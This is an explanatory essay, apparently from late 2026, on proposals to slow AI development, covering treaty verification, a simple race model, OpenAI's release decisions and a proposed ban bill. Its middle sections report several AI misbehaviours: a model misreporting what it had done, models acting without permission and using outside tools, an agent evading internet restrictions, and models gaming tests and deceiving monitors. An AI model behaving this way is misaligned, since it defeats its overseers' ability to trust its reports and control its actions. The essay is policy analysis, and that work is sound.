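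Even a lawful agreement would need a way to check that people were keeping to it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's plan with nuclear treaties. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because they could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a better AI system looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

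The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-player race in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints ahead. A simple example shows when the laggard would stop too. Suppose it values winning at 100 and losing control of AI at −400, gets nothing if it stops, and thinks that racing has a chance $p$ of ending in loss of control and otherwise brings victory. Racing is then worth

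$$100(1-p) - 400p = 100 - 500p$$

so it will race if it thinks $p$ is below 20%. Shortages of chips would slow it down without changing its mind, whereas convincing evidence of danger could make it stop voluntarily. Ignorance about the damage therefore makes delay harder to achieve. The less anyone can prove about the danger, the easier it is for a rival to believe that the danger is small.

Neither the United States nor China welcomed Amodei's proposal that September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". A limit in one country could still reduce accidents there, but could not by itself prevent a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

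### What caution meant in 2026

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its framework. This was strictly caution because of uncertainty. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned a broad release soon, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. All three premises were plausible here, since a hacking tool in the wrong hands could do far more damage than a short delay, OpenAI learned something during the delay, and it controlled the release.

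The company's later decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, often cited as another example, was based much less on ignorance. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that tests had found two faults. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off, since a model that stops at every obstacle isn't much use. OpenAI chose to fix the problem in later models, so the decision rested mainly on the premise that time allows people to prepare.

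Not releasing a model doesn't remove all of its dangers, and a pause in training addresses some that remain. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. The company paused training of its most capable models that September after an agent got around its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They worried that training rewards models for gaming tests, and that the most advanced systems gave deceptive explanations to satisfy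 the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes one researcher who expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

Staff who want to stop training rely mainly on the premise that the worst outcomes outweigh the drawbacks of delay. Their evidence makes it harder to defend the premise that delay would let people learn more, because further months of testing reveal little if the models can deceive the testers. Delay would help only if researchers used it to develop better ways of checking the models. The public can't judge how serious the problem is either, since the sources were anonymous and, as Inc. Russia points out, the companies keep the models' characteristics secret. Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak to the public directly, which would be an easy way to learn more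 whether or not anyone slows down.

Developers also have options between release and a halt. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so society can get some of the benefits of a model without giving everyone access. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes proposals to offer advanced systems only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. With such options, caution sacrifices fewer of those benefits, though researchers warned that internal use carries risks of its own.

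Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much broader measure in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

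The ban depends more than the other measures on the premise that the worst outcomes outweigh the harm of delay. Bostrom's argument about lives that better medicine might save is therefore strongest against the ban, though people who count future generations have the best reason to support it anyway. Other countries would also have to stop, since an American law cannot prevent a foreign company from building superintelligence. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The public would lose less under that ban, because people could keep using existing systems, but inspectors would still need a way to distinguish this work from a data centre's other work.
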